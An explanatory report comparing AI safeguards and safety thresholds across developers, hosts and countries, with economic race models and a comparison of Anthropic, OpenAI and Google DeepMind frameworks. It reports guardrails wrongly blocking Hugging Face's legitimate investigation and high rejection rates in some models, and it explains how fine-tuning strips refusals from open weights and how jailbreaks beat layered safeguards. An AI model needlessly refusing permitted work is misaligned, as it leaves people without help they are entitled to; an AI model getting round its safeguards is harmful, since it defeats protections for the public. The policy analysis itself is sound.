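# Why AI safeguards differ between developers and countries, and what could align them

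## What safeguards and thresholds are, and what it would mean for them to agree

An AI safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of a model causing serious harm. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users, checking who may open an account, and securing its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Developers mostly choose these measures themselves, although some governments now require a few of them. Safeguards can therefore differ greatly between two models of similar ability, depending on who built them, how they were released and which law applies, and they can differ even between two copies of the same model.

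### One request in three settings

Suppose someone asks a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen. If the model is closed-weight, users can reach it only through a service that its developer or a partner controls, and several safeguards can apply. The request is tied to an account. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, the developer has trained the model to refuse, and another filter may block the answer. The company can also notice a pattern across many conversations and close the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned and reported accounts in 2026 after finding use that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

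DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, meaning its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, lets anyone download, run and change the weights. DeepSeek also offers the model through its own service. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how software on that service compares each query with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, the service sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a written set of safety standards, and can then withdraw the answer. These checks are absent when someone runs the same weights on a private machine. The only safeguard left is what R1 learned in training, and the person can train the refusals out.

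DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its control system on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with OpenAI's GPT-4o grading the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the system and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks (text written to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse), the unsafe rate was 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on the plain questions was 22.0%, so R1 looks safer than GPT-4o where it runs with the control system and less safe where it runs without it.

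DeepSeek wrote and ran this test, and many of the questions concern discrimination or everyday ethics, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic misuse. But the weights were the same in both runs, so the gap must come from the service around them. The drawback of that protection was that the share of rejected questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

### From developer to host to user

A host is a company that runs a model on its servers for others, whether or not it built the model. The host of a closed-weight model is usually the developer or a partner the developer chose, while anyone can host an open-weight model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace that listed 29 hosts in late 2025 and found that 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3.1. They say that safety layers vary between hosts, but they measured price, speed and reliability,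 so their data don't show how much the protection varied.

| Step | Safeguards that sit there | Who can switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data; training the model to refuse; guarding unreleased weights | The developer. After an open release, anyone who retrains a copy can remove the refusals; missing knowledge is harder to restore |
| Host | Account checks; filters on requests and answers; monitoring; bans | The host, which may never have installed them |
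| User, or a business building on the model | Human approval of risky actions; a sandbox that keeps an AI agent away from other systems | The user or the business |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards for the company's first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the weights gets both safeguards but not the protections built into OpenAI's own service, so businesses that want those protections have to build their own. OpenAI also cannot add a later fix to every copy or revoke anyone's access.

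How well a host's safeguards work depends on the host. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. That finding assumes a cooperative host and a user of low to medium skill. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a host with a state's resources. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, removes the controls inside the model, although controls on an outside platform can persist.

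Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth and describes four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society, such as laboratories screening orders for DNA. If three independent layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, together they miss one in a thousand, while a private copy with a single layer still misses one in ten. Real layers are less independent, since an attacker can design a prompt to beat each in turn. In tests the report cites, skilled attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time.

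### Thresholds as if-then rules

A threshold is a rule for when a model needs more protection. It usually takes the form "if a test shows that a model has ability X, the developer puts protection Y in place." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer that adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many of the promises in developers' safety frameworks, the published documents in which companies list the dangers they test for and how they plan to respond, take this if-then form.

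Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. That is a lower bar than proof that they would. Two companies could therefore publish the same threshold and apply it to different models, if one acts on doubt and the other waits for proof.

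Thresholds also differ in what they measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large developers, sets out the main options:

- A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers use this type most, because they can test for it. It can miss how people will actually use the model.
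- A risk threshold states a limit on harm itself, in terms of likelihood and severity. Aviation regulators do this when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI version might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Such a rule addresses what people care about, but AI has no long accident record from which to estimate the number.
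- A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> of them, or ten trillion trillion.

Compute is the easiest of these to check but the least reliable guide to danger. Ansari notes that a model that does more computation while answering might need only 10<sup>24</sup> training operations to match another design that needs 10<sup>26</sup>. The first would fall below the European threshold and the second above it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts disagreed about how large a role compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not alone determine whether a system's risk is acceptable.

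### What coherence would require

Safeguards are coherent when models that pose similar risk have at least similar protection, whoever made or runs them. This requires the same trigger for protection, the same protection once triggered, and the same behaviour in use. Any one of these can be missing even when the other two are present.

Triggers don't match when companies define danger differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of leading developers. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same ability can cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

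Companies can respond differently even when their thresholds agree. Two companies may both conclude that a model has become dangerous, but one may add filters and release it while the other keeps it in-house. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, a "High" rating led OpenAI to require safeguards and Meta to withhold release. The outside experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* also did not agree on what a company should do after a threshold breach.

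Behaviour in use can differ under identical rules, as it does between DeepSeek's service and a private copy of R1. It is also hard to measure with a single number. In DeepSeek's test, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate (9.0% and 10.7%), but o1 rejected 50.4% of the questions while Claude rejected 3.6%. Comparing only their refusal rates (the share of requests that a model declines) would have suggested a large difference in safety where the test found little.

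Safeguards can be coherent without being uniform. Anterola and colleagues define harmonization as a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which leaves any company free to be stricter. Their definition covers the trigger and how to measure it, but leaves open much of what should happen once the trigger is reached.

Some differences in safeguards are legitimate because a weaker model needs less protection. OpenAI used this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss. It tested the larger gpt-oss model as built, then retrained copies of it for biological and cyber misuse, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained copies stayed below its "High" capability threshold.

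Wider access for vetted defenders is legitimate too. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reported that the models' guardrails misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models. A service that verified its users could have let the investigators through while still refusing strangers. Supporters of open weights argue more broadly from such cases that defenders need capable models that no supplier can restrict.

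Equally capable models should also be treated differently if their release conditions, the ways people get access to them, differ. Anterola and colleagues scale a model's expected harm by a multiplier that equals 1 for a public service, falls below 1 for access limited to trusted users, and can exceed 1 for open weights. Their values are illustrative, but the direction seems right, because an ability that is tolerable with filters and bans may not be tolerable without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise calls for a different margin of safety for open-weight models, because protections at the point of use are largely unavailable after release.

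A harder case is the argument from marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what the public can already obtain. If people can already download a model with a dangerous ability, withholding another achieves little. OpenAI also used this argument for gpt-oss, finding that existing open models came close to matching the retrained copies on most of the biological tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that each release can look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk keeps rising. Marginal risk can justify one developer's choice at a given moment, but it gives developers no fixed level to agree on.

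### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies began writing threshold rules on their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. That first list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, which later became among the main suppliers of open-weight models.

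Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has breached them. If a company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds, it commits not to develop or deploy the model.

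That last promise is strong, but how much it restricts a company depends on where the company sets its threshold. The commitments let a company base its threshold on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors. Governments and other trusted parties may give input, but the company decides. Two signatories could therefore both keep the promise while using thresholds that outsiders can't compare.

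There was a reasonable case for this freedom in 2024. The science was young, and under the text, companies are expected to revise their approaches as the science develops. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that variety among frameworks may reveal which work best. But at the summit, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said thresholds "need to be interoperable", and 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

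The commitments are also limited by their definition of frontier AI, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, this definition excludes a model some months behind the leading ones, even if it has an ability that made leading developers add safeguards when their own models first reached it. Many open-weight models are in that position.

At least twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but there was no standardised external audit of whether the companies followed them. The gap was wider for open-weight models. As late as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* noted that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to these models.

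## What economic models predict when developers compete on safety

The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so the strength of an AI model's safeguards depends partly on what its developer gains or loses by being careful. Testing and safeguards cost money and can delay a release. A company with a rival close behind may cut back on them even if it would rather every company kept them. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this problem. Some predict weaker safeguards and others don't, mostly because they differ in a handful of assumptions.

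### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

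A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. Every team then picks the same safety level and has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. No team gains by changing its choice when the two effects balance, which happens at

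s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. The paper's formulas also cover teams that know their own ability and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
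|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own ability and µ is high. In that case, only the less able teams cut corners, and adding teams makes it less likely that a team that cuts corners wins.

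Surprisingly, the model is always safest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own. When abilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level s to its lead divided by the enmity e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of just 0.1. When a team knows only its own ability, it sets its safety level in proportion to that ability. With two teams and e = 1, a team with ability 0.8 takes twice the precautions of a team with ability 0.4.

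This suggests one reason developers with the same technology would choose different safeguards. A team that is behind has more to gain from taking risks, and a leader has room to be careful only when it is far ahead. But the model assumes a single prize and a single decision, with no customers or courts to punish carelessness along the way. It also assumes that coming first is very valuable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers to a market often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, developers have less reason to trade safety for speed.

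### Races in which companies can respond to each other

AI companies release models repeatedly and can watch what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this situation more closely in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

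The outcome depends on how high that risk is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing (holding AI back to the speed of safety knowledge) is an equilibrium and racing flat out forever is not. Between the two cutoffs, either outcome can be an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

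In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. This loss of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a simpler game, where each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum chance that unsafe development wipes out a developer's payoff is below about 52%, both choose to be unsafe. Above 92%, both choose to be safe. In between, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe.

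Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of seeing a rival's progress. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. The conclusions differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just adds pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so a firm that sees its rival racing can respond by racing too, and that threat helps keep both in check. Repeated choice fits today's developers better, although a company that thought it was about to win a decisive lead might act more like the 2013 teams.

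*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to more caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

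Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company acting alone. Gan models three labs going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down less than they would if all three followed it, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

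Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that pace. The model therefore shows what a common rule might achieve if the race is already that fast and dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the race is. Gan also held the labs' safety effort fixed, so the main result is more about the speed of research than about filters or refusals.

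### When the weakest provider matters most

The race models mostly concern disasters that a developer's own system causes. Misuse adds another problem, because someone turned away by one provider can try another. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) offers a way to think about this problem.

A public good benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Economists had usually assumed that the total supply was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer described weakest-link goods, for which the total equals the smallest contribution, and best-shot goods, for which it equals the largest. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds one stretch of a sea wall, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the water comes in at the lowest point.

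In Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, two contributors match each other until one reaches the most it is willing to provide. The other then stops too, because providing more alone would add no protection. The contributor who wants less protection therefore determines how much both get.

Voluntary cooperation is still possible under this arrangement. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer ran experiments that strongly supported the theory's prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A landowner who neglects a stretch of wall gets flooded along with everyone else. Cooperation becomes harder when one contributor cares much less about the damage, as a provider might if the victims of misuse are strangers in another country.

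How well AI fits this pattern depends on whether people switch providers when they are blocked. Suppose there are five equally popular providers, four of which stop 95% of misuse attempts while the fifth stops 20%. If nobody switches, 20% of all attempts succeed, but if everyone blocked by a strict provider tries the weak one once, 80.8% succeed. The table adds two variations and shows what happens when providers improve.

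| Situation | Attempts that succeed | If the strict four stop 99% | If the weak one stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 20.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Half of those blocked switch | 50.4% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
| Everyone blocked switches | 80.8% | 80.2% | 52.0% |
| Everyone switches, but the weak provider's model can't do the task | 4.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |

If everyone who is blocked switches to another provider, the strict providers can block four-fifths of the attempts that used to get past them and barely change the result. A modest improvement at the weak provider has a much larger effect. This gives the strict providers little reason to spend more on their own filters, but a strong reason to want a minimum standard for everyone.

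The last row reverses that advice. If the weak provider's model isn't able enough to help, its poor safeguards do no harm, and the outcome depends on the safeguards of the strict four. How long less protected models take to catch up in ability therefore matters a great deal. Some users also probably won't switch providers after a refusal. Casual users may give up, but determined attackers probably won't, so the weakest-link pattern should hold best for the people providers most want to stop.

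Hirshleifer's correction allows for such mixtures by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest-link case. AI misuse lies somewhere between the two, and its position can change as models improve.

Anterola and colleagues argue that competition also weakens the thresholds. Outsiders often can't compare or check them, so a company can choose a looser threshold while claiming to make much the same promise as its competitors. This puts pressure on stricter companies to follow. The problem is similar to Fudenberg and Koh's problem of hidden progress, except that the companies are hiding how careful they are.

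### When one release is enough

A provider with weak filters can improve them later, but an open release of weights is permanent, so one developer can make the decision for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that letting any one actor decide for all can lead to bad outcomes even if nobody is selfish or racing.

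They imagine a group in which any member can take some action that affects everyone. All members want what is best overall, but each makes an independent estimate of whether the action would help, and those estimates contain errors. If the action is harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one of n members goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

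If each of 10 developers independently has a 5% chance of releasing a model that the others would withhold, the chance that someone releases it is 40%. With 20 developers, it is 64%. The most optimistic developer decides for the rest, and a larger group tends to include a more optimistic developer.

The formula holds only if developers' errors are independent. Developers who share test results or rely on the same outside experts will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the chance of a harmful release closer to that of a single developer. The formula also applies only when release is harmful. If release would do more good than harm, having many independent developers is an advantage, because an overcautious few can't stop it. This is a large part of the case for openness, but the formula can't be used to determine which models would do more good than harm.

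Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members could share their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting alone, or accept a group decision they disagree with, such as a majority vote. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when many American researchers paused work on recombinant DNA until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year. National law is a weaker remedy for harms that cross borders, because the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

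Requiring everyone's consent brings the opposite danger, because one pessimist can block an agreement even when it would help. Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own advice, namely that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons.

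Gan defends openness on different grounds. In Gan's model, if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual openness falls well short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. Publishing weights without the research behind them falls even further short.

### Why competition can raise safety

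Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally abandon safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products costly for the companies that sell them. The same pressures could apply to AI developers. Customers may pay more for a reliable model, an accident can ruin a developer's reputation, and courts can make the developer pay damages.

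Askell and colleagues set this out as a game between two companies. A company gets a payoff a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. If it believes its rival will be careful with probability p, then being careful pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 0 if only it is careful, 4 if only it is careless, and 1 if both are careless. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. If liability lowers the payoff for being the only careless company from 4 to 2, a company does better by being careful when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Liability makes trust useful in this example without forcing anyone to be careful, and openness about safety work can then help by giving each company grounds for that trust.

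Tsoy (2026) goes further in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and finds a setting in which competition directly increases spending on safety. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. An agency that invests in safety lowers its costs and wins sales from the others. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, it generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

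The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. This fits the division of work between developers and hosts, since a business close to the customer may have good reason to add protection, while the developer has less reason to build it into the model. Tsoy's result covers ordinary errors that hurt the business using the model, and the paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

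That exclusion matters because these market forces are weakest for severe harms. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are usually not the developer's customers, so their losses don't show up in its sales. Liability could fill part of the gap, but a company can't pay for damage far greater than everything it owns. According to an analysis in *Lawfare*, court claims are useful but secondary, and regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were possible.

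Regulation can also go wrong. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure risk may set rules that are too strict or too lax, and that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. A mistake in a common rule also affects every company. If the rule requires a test that misses the real danger, companies may work on passing that test instead of finding a better one.

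Critics also worry that rules may mainly protect large, established firms from newcomers, a concern Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge. The race models can make this look like a benefit. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers sometimes make everyone better off. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' gains without counting what customers lose when better products arrive later. A complete comparison would have to include higher prices, slower progress and greater concentration of power.

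It is hard to infer a company's motives from its support for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may want common rules because those rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. But an established firm might support the same rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to meet them.

### How large the effects might be

The models can show which way an incentive pushes developers, but not how strongly. Gan's results, for example, depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. When that chance falls from 75% to 25%, the share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest for first place falls from 65% to 44%. When the chance is below about 12%, no strength of competition makes the labs race at the assumed pace.

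The unilateralist's curse is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If each of 10 developers has a 1% chance of making the harmful release instead of 5%, the chance that someone does so drops from 40% to about 10%. Which figure is right depends on how developers actually judge risk and how far they copy one another, and the formula can't determine that. Theory also can't determine how many blocked users try another provider. In the five-provider example, changing that number alone moves the success rate from 20% to 81%.

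## How the developers' published safety rules compare

In several of the economic models, the outcome depends on whether rivals can see how careful each developer is. Much of what outsiders can see comes from the developers' own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written some of the most detailed frameworks, and all three keep changing theirs. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

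### The triggers of the three leading developers

The table paraphrases what leads each company to require stronger protection. The first column follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The second follows version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The third column follows the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

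| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Higher: it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | High: it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
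| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
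| Automated AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress, whether observed or expected | High: it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: it fully automates AI research, shown for example by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, or a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

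OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. It tracks a danger this way only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

Anthropic has one further threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. A company could cross this threshold just by giving an existing model access to more of its systems.

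### Biological weapons: similar wording, different baselines

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biological triggers both concern someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known kind of weapon, and a model that crosses one would probably cross the other. Google DeepMind's trigger concerns a similar person but also depends on how much extra harm to expect.

The companies use different baselines to judge what counts as "extra". OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. An advantage of a fixed date is that the baseline doesn't move when another developer releases a dangerous model.

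Anthropic revised its higher threshold in May 2026. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a leading specialist to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Such a team, for example a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred of these specialists.

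A model can therefore help such a team a great deal without crossing the higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but placed it below that threshold. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model "enables" an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. That test might be easier to meet than replacing the expert, depending on how much help counts as enabling.

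In its planned responses to the higher threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do, because it won't commit to the full list while its rivals are free to ignore it. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters and access controls, to more kinds of request, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends a stronger standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or reliably jailbreak it.

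In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that readers have to trust the company to do what it thinks is right. That seems a fair description of the policy's mitigations, but the policy also makes firmer procedural promises, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

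### One model under three cyber rules

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and tighter protection of the weights. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. OpenAI responded this way because of the uncertainty, without having classified Astra as Critical.

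If Anthropic had built Astra and got the same cyber test results, they would not have crossed any threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy has no cyber threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, had none, and none of the changes Anthropic lists for the four later versions adds one. Astra could still have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research or sabotage for other reasons.

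Whether a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on a forecast of how much additional harm it would cause. If a model can break into hardened systems unaided, but the criminals who would want to use it already have tools that work nearly as well, the additional harm would be small. That model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A model that cannot breach a hardened system might cross only Google DeepMind's, because it could help thousands of mediocre attackers hit poorly defended hospitals and so cause more additional harm than the stronger model.

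An ability is easier to test for than additional harm, and two teams with the same results are more likely to agree about it. But OpenAI's wording also leaves room for judgement. Soon after the April 2025 revision, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the High cyber level as vague. It also pointed out that the level requires automation, although AI could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automates their work.

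Later that year OpenAI explained the level differently. A model would count as High if it could develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it could "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions. Assistance is a lower threshold than automation, so this partly answers the criticism. But anyone comparing only the frameworks would miss the change in how OpenAI interprets its own rule.

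The missing threshold in Anthropic's policy says even less about how the company treats cyber misuse. Anthropic blocks many cyber requests by default and lifts some of the blocks for security professionals it has vetted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each:

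| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access, for incident response, malware analysis and similar work | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Anthropic ran this test itself, and the test does not show how well the blocks hold up against someone trying to get round them. It does show that a company can have strong cyber safeguards in its products while its main policy has no cyber trigger, meaning a published level of cyber ability at which the company must do more. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, that covers cyberattacks.

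### When AI speeds up AI research

All three companies set numerical thresholds for the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level uses a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months.

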